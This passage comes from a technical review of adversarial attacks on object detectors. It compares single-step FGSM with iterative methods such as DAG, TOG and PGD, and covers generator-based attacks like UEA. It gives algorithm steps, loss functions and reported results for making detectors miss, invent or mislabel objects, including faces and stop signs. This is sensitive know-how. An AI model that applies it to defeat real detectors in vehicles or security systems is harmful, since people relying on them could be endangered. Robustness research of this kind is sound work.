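The sum is now $0.3 + a - 12b$, so a full step lowers $a$ and raises $b$. This pushes $z_2$ down to −1.6, much further than necessary, while $z_1$ rises to 0.6 and keeps the object in the output. More steps against the same sum would not help, since its gradient never changes. If the attack instead leaves each box out of the sum while its score is below 0, the object disappears after seven steps of 0.02.

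A single step would also have worked if the attacker had counted the first box twice. But to find such weights in advance, the attacker would need each box's gradient separately, and one backward pass gives only the gradient of one weighted sum. With thousands of boxes, repeated steps may identify the ones that need more weight with less computation.

Practical losses do some of this weighting automatically. Wu and colleagues, who trained printable patterns to hide people from detectors, minimised

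$$\sum_i \max\{s_i + 1,\ 0\}^2$$

where $s_i$ is the score of box $i$ and a positive score counts as a detection. The gradient is larger for higher scores and is zero for any score below −1, so the pattern does not waste effort on boxes that are already well below the threshold.

*Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks* (Yang, Wiliem and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of loss on a real face detector. One version of the attack summed the loss over all the boxes for a face, and the other used only the box with the highest loss. Both could take up to 40 steps. On a dataset of photographs with 5,171 labelled faces, the first hid 94.6% of the faces that the detector had originally found and the second hid 93.8%. On a harder dataset, neither version was consistently better. An iterative attack can evidently succeed by targeting one box at a time, as in the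 two-box example. The comparison did not include single-step attacks, where the example suggests the choice of loss would matter much more.

### Interference between objects

Perturbations for neighbouring objects can also disrupt each other. Yang and colleagues pasted copies of a face into a grid and attacked them all with an iterative version of FGSM. The attack hid the face in every image that contained only one, but it hid 18.3% of the faces when 81 were placed 40 pixels apart. The changes that would hide one face altered pixels that mattered for the next.

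Cropping the gradients solved this problem, which iteration alone had not. For each face, Yang and colleagues computed a separate gradient and kept only the part inside the area that most affects that face's score. This raised the success rate on the crowded grids to more than 90%, but it needs one backward pass per face at every step. A version that used only one backward pass for all the faces and then cropped the result hid 51% of the 81 faces. On the photographs, which contained fewer faces, this version did as well as the full method (94.9%), compared with 53.9% without cropping.

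### Thresholds and non-maximum suppression

The scores change smoothly with the pixels, but the list of boxes changes abruptly. In the first two-box example, the scores after fourteen steps are 0.04 and −0.16, and the detector still reports the object. The fifteenth step removes it. If the attacker then kept using the same rule, the sixteenth step would target the second box, lower $a$ to 0.08 and bring the object back with a score of 0.04.

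NMS also adds jumps. SSD uses an overlap limit of 0.45, so a small shift that reduces the overlap of two boxes from 0.46 to 0.44 makes a deleted box reappear, even if no score has changed. Zhang and Wang (2019) point out in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* that NMS uses both class scores and box positions, so an attack on either can affect which boxes it keeps.

The loss does not reflect these jumps, but an iterative attack can handle them by running the detector after each step and stopping as soon as the output is wrong in the intended way. A single-step attack has to set its step size without testing the result. This advantage of iteration comes from checking the output, which requires only a forward pass, rather than from computing new gradients.

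### Losses that pull in different directions

Different parts of a detector's loss can require different changes to the same pixel. Zhang and Wang tested this on SSD with one gradient step and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. They measured the candidate boxes before NMS, which could otherwise mix the effects on classification and localisation. A step against the classification loss also made the boxes less accurate, and a step against the localisation loss also reduced classification accuracy. They attribute this to the layers the two tasks share.

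However, the gradients of the two losses differed in size and often in direction. If the classification loss has a gradient of +3 at some pixel and the localisation loss has −1, a step that raises their sum will increase the pixel's value, which harms classification but makes the box position more accurate. To avoid such conflicts when generating training examples, Zhang and Wang take one step against each loss separately, starting from the same image, and keep the result with the higher total loss. This requires two backward passes but no sequence of updates, so it is another case in which a different construction provides some of the benefit of iteration.

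Two later papers also try to avoid the conflict. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports that attacking the total loss worked about as well as attacking the classification loss alone, or worse. It used the attacks to generate training images, so the result is only indirect evidence of how much damage they do. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) argues that an image made from either the classification or the localisation loss is unlikely to attack both tasks, and recommends the objectness loss instead. This claim is stronger than the SSD experiment supports, because each attack in that experiment harmed both tasks. The claim and the experiment can be reconciled if attacking one task usually harms the other less than a direct attack would.

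### Dense Adversary Generation

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang et al., 2017) introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an early iterative attack designed for Faster R-CNN. Because that detector's region proposals depend on the image, a perturbation that defeats the original proposals may lead it to generate new ones that it classifies correctly. DAG therefore attacks a very dense set of proposals, so that any new one should lie close to one it has already attacked.

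The algorithm works as follows:

1. The attacker raises the overlap limit for NMS in the proposal stage from 0.70 to 0.90. Fewer proposals count as duplicates, and their average number rises from about 300 to about 3,000 per image.
2. From these, the attacker keeps every proposal that has an IoU above 0.1 with a true object and a score above 0.1 for that object's class.
3. Each remaining proposal receives a wrong label, which comes from a random reshuffling of the classes.
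4. At each iteration, the attacker runs the network and finds the active set, which consists of the proposals that it still classifies correctly.
5. A backward pass gives the direction that raises the wrong label's score and lowers the correct label's score, summed over the active set. The attacker scales this so that the largest change to any pixel value is 0.5 on the 0–255 scale, and adds it to the image.
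6. The attack stops when the active set is empty or after 150 iterations.

If $T_m$ is the active set at iteration $m$, $f_c(X_m, t)$ the score of proposal $t$ for class $c$, $l_t$ the correct label and $l'_t$ the wrong one, the update is

$$r_m = \sum_{t \in T_m} \nabla_{X_m}\big[f_{l'_t}(X_m, t) - f_{l_t}(X_m, t)\big], \qquad X_{m+1} = X_m + \frac{0.5}{\|r_m\|_\infty}\, r_m$$

The active set has the same effect as dropping suppressed boxes from the sum in the second two-box example. A proposal leaves the sum once the network misclassifies it and returns if the network classifies it correctly again after a later step. The stopping rule is looser than the loss because any wrong label removes a proposal from the active set, even if it isn't the label the attacker assigned.

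Xie and colleagues tested DAG on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. It reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 58.7% to 3.6% with the small ZF backbone and from 69.1% to 5.9% with the larger VGG-16 backbone. Shuffling the rows and columns of the perturbations left mAP at 58.3% and 68.7%, so the damage depended on their pattern rather than their magnitude.

The attack took an average of 47 iterations on the first detector and 41 on the second, and fewer than 1% of images reached the iteration limit with proposals still active. Considering more proposals made the attack stronger but slower to converge, which is consistent with competing boxes being a reason to iterate.

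An attack with the larger budgets common today might not need more than 40 gradients. DAG changes no pixel value by more than half a level per iteration, so even a pixel that always moved in the same direction would need 16 iterations to change by 8 levels. Its finished perturbations were also very small. On the ZF detector, their root-mean-square size was 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.6 of a brightness level, whereas an FGSM step with a budget of 8 changes almost every value by 8 levels. Some of DAG's iterations therefore went into keeping the perturbation small.

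DAG also fits its perturbation closely to one network. Perturbations computed on the ZF detector reduced the VGG-16 detector's mAP only from 69.1% to 66.0%. The arguments for repeated steps apply to the model used to compute the gradients, and a lower loss on that model may help the attacker little against a different detector.

### TOG

DAG depends on a proposal stage, so, as Chow and colleagues note, it cannot directly attack one-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, instead built their attacks on the detector's ordinary training loss. The name stands for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient". All the attacks on individual images use the PGD update with the sign reversed, so that each step lowers a loss:

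$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\Big[x'_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'_t} L^*(x'_t, O^*)\big)\Big]$$

Here $O^*$ is the list of detections that defines the attack and $L^*$ is the loss. The attacker starts from the original image and runs the victim at each iteration. If the output meets the goal, the attack stops. Otherwise the attacker takes another step, up to ten in total.

The choice of $O^*$ and $L^*$ determines the outcome:

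- For vanishing, $O^*$ is an empty list and $L^*$ is the training loss.
- For fabrication, $O^*$ is the detector's own output on the original image and $L^*$ is the negative of the training loss. The attack drives the detector away from its original answer.
- For mislabelling, $O^*$ keeps the original boxes but gives them wrong labels, and $L^*$ is the training loss. The wrong label can be the class that the detector considers least likely or the one that it ranks second.

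In their later paper, whose formulas the first section gave, Chow and colleagues use only the objectness loss for vanishing and fabrication. For vanishing on YOLOv3 the two versions are equivalent. The position and class terms apply only to boxes that are responsible for an object, and an empty list has none. Apart from a constant factor, what remains is

$$\sum_i -\log(1 - C_i)$$

where $C_i$ is the objectness probability of candidate $i$. The sign function removes the constant factor. For fabrication the change is real, because the original version also disturbs the positions and labels of boxes that the detector already reports.

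TOG's vanishing loss covers every candidate, like the loss that solved the first two-box example in a single step. It also adjusts each box's weight as the attack proceeds. If $C_i$ is the logistic function of a raw score, the gradient of the loss with respect to that score is $C_i$. A box with a probability of 0.9 therefore counts 90 times as much as one with 0.01, and its influence fades as the attack suppresses it. Position and class losses cannot conflict here because the vanishing loss includes neither. The remaining reasons to iterate are curvature, the changing weights and the chance to check the output.

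Chow and colleagues used a budget of 0.031 on the 0–1 scale (about 8/255) and steps of 0.008. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit in four steps. After that, only pixels whose gradient has changed sign can still change, so the remaining six steps mainly correct earlier changes.

The original results, obtained with the ten-step limit, show how vulnerable the detectors of the time were. Each figure is the mAP, in per cent, on the full test set.

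| Detector and dataset | No attack | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, second-ranked class | Mislabelling, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53), VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet), VOC | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 0.45 |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53), COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 7.02 | 0.90 |

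On YOLOv3 with VOC, the vanishing attack removed almost all of the detector's accuracy. SSD resisted vanishing somewhat better than mislabelling. Missing objects, false objects and wrong labels all reduce mAP, so a low score is not proof that an attack had its intended effect. In their later paper, Chow and colleagues added a success rate for each attack goal. For vanishing, it is the share of originally detected objects that no box covers after the attack.

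All of these runs allowed ten steps, so they do not show how much of the damage came from the first. A later comparison in *NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes FGSM, a single-step attack. It used a Faster R-CNN on COCO, with a budget of 8/255 and mAP measured at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The detector scored 51.0% without an attack, 17.8% under FGSM, 8.9% under TOG, 4.0% under PGD and 3.4% under DAG. Repeated steps did more damage on both COCO and VOC, as expected from the theory, but FGSM lowered mAP by about 71% as much as PGD did on COCO and about 62% as much on VOC.

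## Controlled comparisons of one step with ten

The *NumbOD* figures compare attacks that each have their own loss and update rule. Running the same attack with one step and then with several tests the effect of repetition more directly. Nguyen and colleagues did something close to this in their survey. They attacked a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone (the network that computes its feature maps) and a YOLOv3 with a Darknet-53 backbone, using images from the COCO 2017 validation set. Each attack had either one query or ten, and most had to keep every pixel change within 10/255.

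A query is one call to the victim, and the computation behind it depends on the attack. TOG uses the detector's own training loss and gets one gradient from each call, so each query is one gradient step. CAT (which Winter and colleagues call CAA) and EBAD compute their perturbations on surrogate models and call the victim to check the result and adjust the plan, so they can take many gradient steps between calls. DPatch and DPAttack change visible patches, and Nguyen and colleagues exempted them from the cap because it would have made them useless.

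The tables below give each value at one query and then at ten. The drop, recomputed from the scores, is the share of the clean mAP that the attack removed. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures distortion in decibels, with higher values meaning less distortion.

Faster R-CNN, clean mAP 58.1%:

| Attack | mAP under attack, % | Drop, % | Seconds per image | PSNR, dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG, untargeted | 48.3 / 25.8 | 16.9 / 55.6 | 0.80 / 3.86 | 32.79 / 32.13 |
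| TOG, fabrication | 51.4 / 45.0 | 11.5 / 22.5 | 1.12 / 8.66 | 32.76 / 32.02 |
| TOG, vanishing | 44.8 / 40.2 | 22.9 / 30.8 | 0.76 / 6.94 | 32.78 / 32.20 |
| EBAD, one surrogate | 44.0 / 45.1 | 24.3 / 22.4 | 5.10 / 20.03 | 32.05 / 31.83 |
| EBAD, two surrogates | 44.4 / 45.0 | 23.6 / 22.5 | 3.75 / 32.32 | 31.96 / 31.76 |
| CAT, two surrogates | 54.4 / 48.4 | 6.4 / 16.7 | 4.18 / 28.55 | 33.31 / 33.26 |
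| DPAttack (no cap) | 46.8 / 46.5 | 19.4 / 20.0 | 0.33 / 2.37 | 25.62 / 25.57 |
| DPatch (no cap) | 55.3 / 54.4 | 4.8 / 6.4 | 0.21 / 4.51 | 36.21 / 36.07 |

YOLOv3, clean mAP 52.8%:

| Attack | mAP under attack, % | Drop, % | Seconds per image | PSNR, dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG, untargeted | 45.0 / 21.7 | 14.8 / 58.9 | 0.31 / 0.85 | 32.71 / 32.14 |
| TOG, vanishing | 39.9 / 32.1 | 24.4 / 39.2 | 0.16 / 1.16 | 32.76 / 32.23 |
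| EBAD, one surrogate | 39.2 / 41.2 | 25.8 / 22.0 | 1.47 / 7.65 | 32.07 / 31.79 |
| EBAD, two surrogates | 42.4 / 42.4 | 19.7 / 19.7 | 3.36 / 27.27 | 32.01 / 31.71 |
| CAT, two surrogates | 48.1 / 44.3 | 8.9 / 16.1 | 4.18 / 28.55 | 33.31 / 33.26 |
| DPAttack (no cap) | 45.0 / 45.0 | 14.8 / 14.8 | 0.33 / 2.37 | 25.62 / 25.57 |
| DPatch (no cap) | 51.4 / 50.7 | 2.7 / 4.0 | 0.12 / 1.04 | 36.04 / 35.18 |

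### Four percentages that do not add up

Drops calculated from the clean scores of 58.1% and 52.8% and the printed mAP values match 26 of the 30 drops in the preprint to within a hundredth of a point. For each of the other four, either the printed drop or the mAP beside it is wrong.

For fabrication on Faster R-CNN at ten queries, the preprint gives a drop of 14.77%. This value seems to use YOLOv3's clean score by mistake, since a fall from 52.8% to 45.0% is a drop of 14.77%. From Faster R-CNN's own clean score of 58.1%, the drop is 22.5%. With the printed figure, a single step would appear to achieve 78% of the ten-step effect, but with the corrected figure it achieves 51%.

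For untargeted TOG on YOLOv3 at ten queries, the printed drop is 60.22%, but recomputing it from the printed mAP of 21.7% gives 58.9%. An mAP of 21.0% would give the printed drop, so the error could be in either the mAP or the drop. For DPAttack on YOLOv3, the printed drop is 22.68% at both settings, but the mAP of 45.0% implies 14.8%. Nguyen and colleagues single out the 22.68% drop as significant, but the recomputed drop is about a third smaller.

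### Untargeted and vanishing attacks

Untargeted TOG gains the most from repetition. One step achieves 30% of the ten-step drop on Faster R-CNN and 25% on YOLOv3. For vanishing TOG, one step achieves 74% on Faster R-CNN and 62% on YOLOv3. Vanishing TOG does more damage than untargeted TOG on both detectors with one step, but less with ten.

The conflicting losses and competing boxes from the previous section are a plausible reason for this. The untargeted attack raises the whole training loss, while the vanishing attack has a single goal and, on YOLOv3, a loss that covers every candidate box, so its first gradient already gives the attacker much of the information needed. The attacks also have different limits under mAP, because an untargeted attack can lower it with any kind of error, while a partly successful vanishing attack leaves the remaining detections accurate.

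However, the ten-step vanishing attack was surprisingly weak in this experiment. It left an mAP of 32.1%, whereas Chow and colleagues' own ten-step version reduced YOLOv3's mAP on COCO to below 1% with a smaller budget. Nguyen and colleagues had rewritten TOG for a different software framework, following the description in the original paper, and they warn that results may differ for this reason. If ten steps can remove almost all of the mAP, a single step that removes a quarter of it achieves about a quarter of the ten-step effect rather than 62%. A faithful version might also do more damage in its first step, so the original results do not show how one step compares with ten.

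Implementation details can easily cause such differences. Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, also ran TOG on models from MMDetection, the library that Nguyen and colleagues used. These models compute gradients only in training mode but make predictions in testing mode. Li and Shafto therefore reset the model after every iteration to keep its internal statistics from drifting away from those of the model under test.

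### Did the single step use the whole budget?

A single step is at its strongest, under the linear approximation, when it moves every pixel by the full budget. The distortion figures give a rough check. If $r$ is the root-mean-square change on the 0–255 scale, then

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{r}$$

A step of 10 levels at every pixel gives a PSNR of 28.1 dB. The one-query TOG images have a PSNR of 32.7 to 32.8 dB, or a change of about 5.9 levels. The ten-query images are slightly more distorted, at 6.2 to 6.4 levels. Taken at face value, these figures mean that neither setting used the whole budget, and that the nine extra steps did more damage almost entirely by giving the perturbation a better pattern rather than by making it larger.

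The figure of 5.9 levels has several possible explanations. The single step may have been about six levels long. The attack may instead have used a random start, as PGD often does. Random values spread evenly between −10 and 10, followed by a step of two levels and clipping to the budget, give 32.7 dB. In that case, most of the change to the image would come from random noise and only a small part from the gradient. The attack may also have worked on a resized copy, and restoring the original size would then smooth out part of a full 10-level perturbation and add some blur.

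In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues found that random noise with a maximum of 10 levels lowered mAP by 5.85% on the same Faster R-CNN and 2.84% on the same YOLOv3. One step of untargeted TOG lowered it about three times as much on Faster R-CNN and about five times as much on YOLOv3, so noise alone would not explain TOG's effect. DPatch did about as much damage as noise at either setting, and CAT at one query did barely more than noise on Faster R-CNN. DPatch normally needs far more iterations, so its result here is weak evidence about patches in general.

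The *NumbOD* comparison suggests that a full-size step can remove far more mAP. There, FGSM with a budget of 8/255 removed 65% of a Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO, almost four times the 16.9% that one query of untargeted TOG removed with a larger cap. The losses and implementations differed, so step size may not account for the whole gap. Even so, a single gradient can probably remove more than 16.9%.

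### Why EBAD gains nothing from more queries

EBAD did more damage with one query than with ten in three of the four tests, by at most 2 points of mAP, and the same damage in the fourth. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because EBAD adapts PGD from image classification, where the aim is to lower accuracy, and does not target mAP directly.

EBAD's goal supports this explanation, because the attack tries to make the detector give a chosen object a chosen wrong label. Suppose the attacker wants a dog to be labeled "boat", but the first attempt makes the detector miss the dog. This counts as a failure, so EBAD tries again. If the second attempt produces the label "boat", the attack succeeds, but it may lower mAP no more than the first attempt did.

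This result does not show that one gradient step is as good as ten, because one query of EBAD involves much more computation than one step. With a single surrogate, one EBAD query took 5.10 seconds on Faster R-CNN, while ten queries of untargeted TOG took 3.86 seconds. On YOLOv3, the times were 1.47 and 0.85 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues write that EBAD's single-query performance beats all other methods. That is true of the version with one surrogate, but with two surrogates, EBAD did less damage to YOLOv3 than a single step of vanishing TOG and took 21 times as long.

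### Why ten queries take less than ten times as long

Going from one query to ten multiplied the time of most attacks by between 3 and 9. A fixed cost per image, for instance for loading the image and preparing the model, would have this effect. If each run takes a fixed time $F$ plus a time $s$ for each query, the two measurements for untargeted TOG on Faster R-CNN give

$$F + s = 0.80, \qquad F + 10s = 3.86$$

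so $s = 0.34$ and $F = 0.46$ seconds. More than half of the single-query time would then be overhead. On YOLOv3 the same calculation gives 0.06 seconds per query and 0.25 seconds of overhead. Early stopping, which is part of the original TOG, is another possible cause.

These estimates are rough. DPatch on Faster R-CNN took 21 times as long with ten queries as with one, which would imply a negative fixed time if each query took equally long. On Faster R-CNN, one-query EBAD was slower with one surrogate than with two, although two should need more computation. The timings are precise enough to distinguish a fraction of a second from half a minute, but not to determine the exact time per step.

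In an older comparison, from 2020, Xu, Zhu and Wang tested six attacks for effectiveness, time, number of iterations and distortion, and found much larger differences in time. According to Nguyen and colleagues, UEA and the printable patch by Thys and colleagues took at most 0.05 seconds per image, while DAG, R-AP, Daedalus and the "invisible cloak" took from one minute to more than ten. DAG and R-AP used 50 to 100 queries, and Daedalus used more than 600.

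The gap between 0.05 seconds and a minute is a factor of at least 1,200, but it reflects more than the time added by extra steps. UEA's generator and Thys's patch both require training beforehand, and the 0.05 seconds per image can hardly include that training. The attacks also targeted different detectors. The summary by Nguyen and colleagues lists three attacks on one-stage detectors and three on a two-stage detector, so each attack evidently ran on only one of the two types.

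### From ten iterations to two hundred

Li and Shafto varied the number of steps over a higher range. They studied intent obfuscation, in which the attacker perturbs one object to disrupt the detection of another that does not overlap it. For example, a perturbed bench might make a detector miss a stop sign, and the attacker could then deny having targeted the sign.

They ran TOG for 10, 50, 100 and 200 iterations on YOLOv3, SSD, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN. They tested each combination of detector, attack and number of iterations on the same 4,000 COCO images, with the same chosen objects. For untargeted, vanishing and mislabelling attacks, they judged success by what happened to the one target object rather than by mAP.

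More iterations significantly increased success for all five detectors and all three attacks. Li and Shafto fitted a logistic regression relating the odds of success to the logarithm of the number of iterations. Their coefficients imply that a tenfold increase in iterations, such as from 10 to 100, multiplies the odds of success by the following factors.

| Detector | Vanishing | Mislabelling | Untargeted |
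|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| SSD | 3.7 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| RetinaNet | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3.2 | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Tripling the odds of success would raise a success rate from 10% to 25%. Mislabelling gained most from extra iterations, perhaps because the attacker has to reach one particular class and not just leave the correct one. The untargeted attack gained least, the opposite of its result in Nguyen and colleagues' test, probably because it acts on every object in the image while the score counts only one. Extra steps can keep damaging other detections without bringing the attack closer to success on the scored object.

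The lowest setting was ten iterations, so the regression should not be extrapolated to one. Extrapolation is especially doubtful because Li and Shafto set the step size by dividing the full brightness range by the number of iterations. On a scale from 0 to 1, each of ten steps changed a pixel by 0.1, and each of 200 steps changed it by 0.005. A single step under the same rule would set every colour value in the perturbed object to 0 or 1.

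Repeating the tests with a cap of 0.05 gave slightly lower success but the same trends. Under this cap, the ten-iteration attack's step of 0.1 is as wide as the whole permitted range. The attack could reach the cap in its first step, and after that it could only hold a pixel at one limit or move it to the other. The 200-iteration attack used steps a tenth the size of the cap. The experiment therefore changed both the step size and the number of iterations, and the benefit may come from either.

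Li and Shafto's randomised experiment took about 100 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor. The computing time that such sweeps need may be one reason why few papers report attack strength at many different step counts.

### FGSM against PGD on newer detectors

In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Al Islam and El-Wakeel compared FGSM with ten-step PGD on YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8 model. They trained it on images from a small robot car that sends its camera frames to a server, and kept 30% of the 2,414 images for testing. Both attacks had white-box access and used the detector's full training loss.

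| Attack, budget 0.04 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| FGSM | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| PGD, ten steps | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The additional steps affected recall much more than precision. The drop in precision under FGSM was 69% as large as under PGD, but the drop in recall was only 42% as large. After FGSM, the detector still found about two thirds of the objects it had found before, and after PGD it found less than a quarter. For an attacker who wants objects to disappear, the additional steps therefore helped more than the precision results suggest. In TOG, by contrast, the vanishing attack lost relatively little effectiveness when limited to one step, but Al Islam and El-Wakeel did not use a vanishing loss.

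Al Islam and El-Wakeel equate a budget of 0.04 with 8/255, but 8/255 is 0.031, and 0.04 is about 10/255. The mismatch applies to both attacks, so it does not affect the comparison between them, but it does affect comparisons with other papers. PGD used a step of 0.01 at every budget. At a budget of 0.04, four steps could reach the limit, which left six of the ten for corrections, as in TOG. At 0.01, the first PGD step was the same size as the single FGSM step, so the attacks differed only in PGD's nine remaining steps.

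For transformers, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* tested FGSM and PGD on four versions of DETR, using 5,000 images from COCO and 1,871 from the driving dataset KITTI. Both attacks used the classification loss and ignored the boxes. The paper concludes that even these basic attacks seriously harm DETR. Its transfer tests are less useful for comparing one step with many, because $\epsilon$ was 0.05 for FGSM and 0.03 for PGD. The printed formula for PGD also uses $\epsilon$ as the size of each step and defines the total limit through a separate constraint set, so even equal values of $\epsilon$ might not give the two attacks equal budgets.

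The paper's transfer rate also complicates the comparison, because it divides the victim's drop in average precision by the surrogate's. Suppose a single-step attack lowers the surrogate's average precision by 10 points and the victim's by 8, while an iterative attack lowers them by 40 and 20. The single-step attack has the higher transfer rate, 0.8 against 0.5, although it does less than half as much damage to the victim.

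### How far the results extend to other detectors

Nguyen and colleagues compared one query with ten on only two detectors, both designed before 2020. In other tests, they ran EBAD on 500 COCO images with the same model as surrogate and victim, and the drop in mAP ranged from 8.0% on DETR to 43.4% on a YOLOv3 with a small MobileNet backbone. The drop was 14.9% on GLIP, a detector trained on images together with text, and 22.8% on a YOLOv3 with the larger Darknet-53 backbone. Since the strength of the attack varied fivefold between detectors, the share of it that a single step can achieve may vary widely too.

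*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* describes an attack on the YOLOv8 family that continues until no detections remain or it reaches another limit. Larger models required more iterations, roughly in proportion to their size. The arrangement of objects also mattered. In one image with separate boxes, the attack removed every detection after 90 iterations, but in another, where an orange's box lay inside a person's, it needed about 580.

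This is consistent with the earlier argument about competing boxes and interference between objects, though two images are only an illustration. The iteration counts also depend on the attack's design. The attack adds a multiple of the raw gradient instead of its sign, so a pixel with a small gradient hardly changes in each iteration. Attacks on larger models took more iterations and distorted the images more, so the additional iterations made the perturbation larger as well as better.

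The detection part of *SemSegBench & DetecBench* provides a much broader set of measurements, covering 61 detectors under FGSM, BIM and PGD with a budget of 8/255 and up to 20 iterations. All of its evaluation results are public. Its main reliability measure uses only the iterative attacks because it ranks detectors by their worst-case performance. Accuracy on clean images had a weak positive correlation with accuracy under attack, and the exceptions that did well on both were detectors with large backbones. In the same project's image segmentation tests, the iterative attacks at 8/255 made almost every model fail completely. Such failures complicate comparisons of step counts, because once an attack has reduced a score to nearly zero, further steps can barely lower it, and a single step may look closer to ten than it would at a smaller budget.

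### Step sizes chosen for iteration

A comparison that changes only the number of steps can be unfair, because the best step size depends on the number of steps. A step of two levels suits a ten-step attack with a budget of eight levels, but a single-step attack would normally use all eight at once. Keeping the step size at two therefore handicaps the single-step attack. Tuning the step size separately for each attack would compare the best version of each.

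A poorly chosen step size can also weaken the iterative attack. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) investigated why PGD had done less damage than FGSM to network traffic classifiers, which work on tables of numbers instead of images. With the number of steps fixed at ten, PGD became stronger as the step size grew from 0.005 to 0.10, and it did more damage than FGSM at 0.05 and above. The paper attributes the weakness of small steps to clipping at the edge of the budget. That explanation is incomplete, because ten steps of 0.01 in a constant direction would reach a limit of 0.033 and stay there. The gradient must also have changed direction, or something else in the procedure must have kept the attack away from the edge.

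In attacks on detectors, Al Islam and El-Wakeel used one PGD step size for all budgets, and Li and Shafto set theirs according to the number of iterations. Neither study reports a separate search for the best step size at each setting. The measured advantage of ten steps over one is therefore specific to the pairs of settings compared, and a better step size for either attack could widen or narrow it.

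## Reported results for trained generators and universal perturbations

The attacks in the last section optimise each perturbation at the moment of attack, so taking fewer steps reduces computation but usually makes them weaker. Trained generators and universal perturbations move the optimisation to an earlier training stage. This adds training time, and the resulting perturbation usually fits each image less closely.

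### From attack time to training time

Let $\ell$ be a loss that is low when the attack succeeds. An iterative attack looks for the best perturbation for one image $x$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta)$$

A generator attack looks for one set of weights $\Theta$ that works well on average over $N$ training images:

$$\min_{\Theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(x_i + G_\Theta(x_i)\big)$$

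Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained such networks against image classifiers and segmentation models. Each training step has four parts:

1. The generator $G$ receives an image and outputs a perturbation.
2. The attacker scales the perturbation down if it exceeds the budget, adds it to the image and clips the result to valid pixel values.
3. The target model, whose weights stay fixed, processes the altered image, and the attacker computes the loss.
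4. A backward pass runs through the target model and then the generator, and the attacker updates the generator's weights.

The gradient that reaches the generator is the same input gradient that FGSM and PGD use. Training uses it to update weights that the generator later uses to perturb every image, rather than to change one image as PGD does.

The same setup produces a universal perturbation if the generator receives a fixed random pattern instead of an image, because its output is then always the same. With a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, such a perturbation fooled the VGG-16 classifier on 83.7% of test images. An older method, which adds up perturbations for individual images, reached 78.8%.

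A universal perturbation is more of a compromise across images than a generator's perturbations are, because it must change each pixel the same way in every image. If raising a certain pixel helps the attack on one image and hinders it on another, a generator can raise it in the first and lower it in the second, provided it has learned to tell such images apart.

On the target model, neither a trained generator nor a universal perturbation can beat the best perturbation for an individual image under the same budget, since a per-image search could in principle find the same perturbation. But ten PGD steps may miss the best perturbation, so a generator could still beat a particular iterative attack. This limit does not apply when the attack is tested on a detector that was not used in training.

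### Hiding faces from Faster R-CNN

An early generator attack on a detector came from Bose and Aarabi (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*. They trained a generator against a Faster R-CNN that detects faces, using the loss

$$\|x-x'\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max\{Z_i^{\text{face}} - Z_i^{\text{background}},\ 0\}$$

where $Z_i$ is a score for proposal $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the balance between a small perturbation and a successful attack. The second term penalises every proposal that the detector still classifies as a face. The formula in the paper has the two scores the other way round, which would reward the generator for leaving faces detectable, but the accompanying description fits the order given here.

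Bose and Aarabi's attack reduced the number of detected faces from 597 to 3 on 600 test images, with a confidence threshold of 0.7. In training, they found it crucial to take several gradient steps on each image, sometimes until the loss converged, before moving to the next.

The generator made 1,000 perturbations in 1.21 seconds, compared with 2.21 seconds for FGSM. It is faster because FGSM needs a forward and a backward pass through the much larger detector. But FGSM's 2.2 milliseconds per image is surprisingly short, since the timings by Nguyen and colleagues imply about 0.34 seconds per gradient step on a Faster R-CNN, more than a hundred times as long. If the FGSM measurement left out part of the detector, the generator's true speed advantage would be larger. Bose and Aarabi compared the two attacks only on running time, so their experiment does not show whether the generator hides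 more faces than FGSM.

### How UEA works

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), a single attack intended to work on both Faster R-CNN and SSD and to be fast enough for video. Its generator is trained against Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone, without using SSD.

The training loss has four terms:

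- The GAN loss involves a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell perturbed images from originals. The generator learns to make this difficult.
- The similarity loss is the Euclidean distance between the perturbed image and the original. It discourages large changes but sets no hard limit on them.
- The class loss is DAG's, applied to region proposals with a score of at least 0.7.
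- The feature loss disrupts the feature maps inside the backbone.

The feature loss is the new part:

$$L_{\text{fea}} = \sum_m \big\| A_m \circ (X_m - R_m) \big\|_2$$

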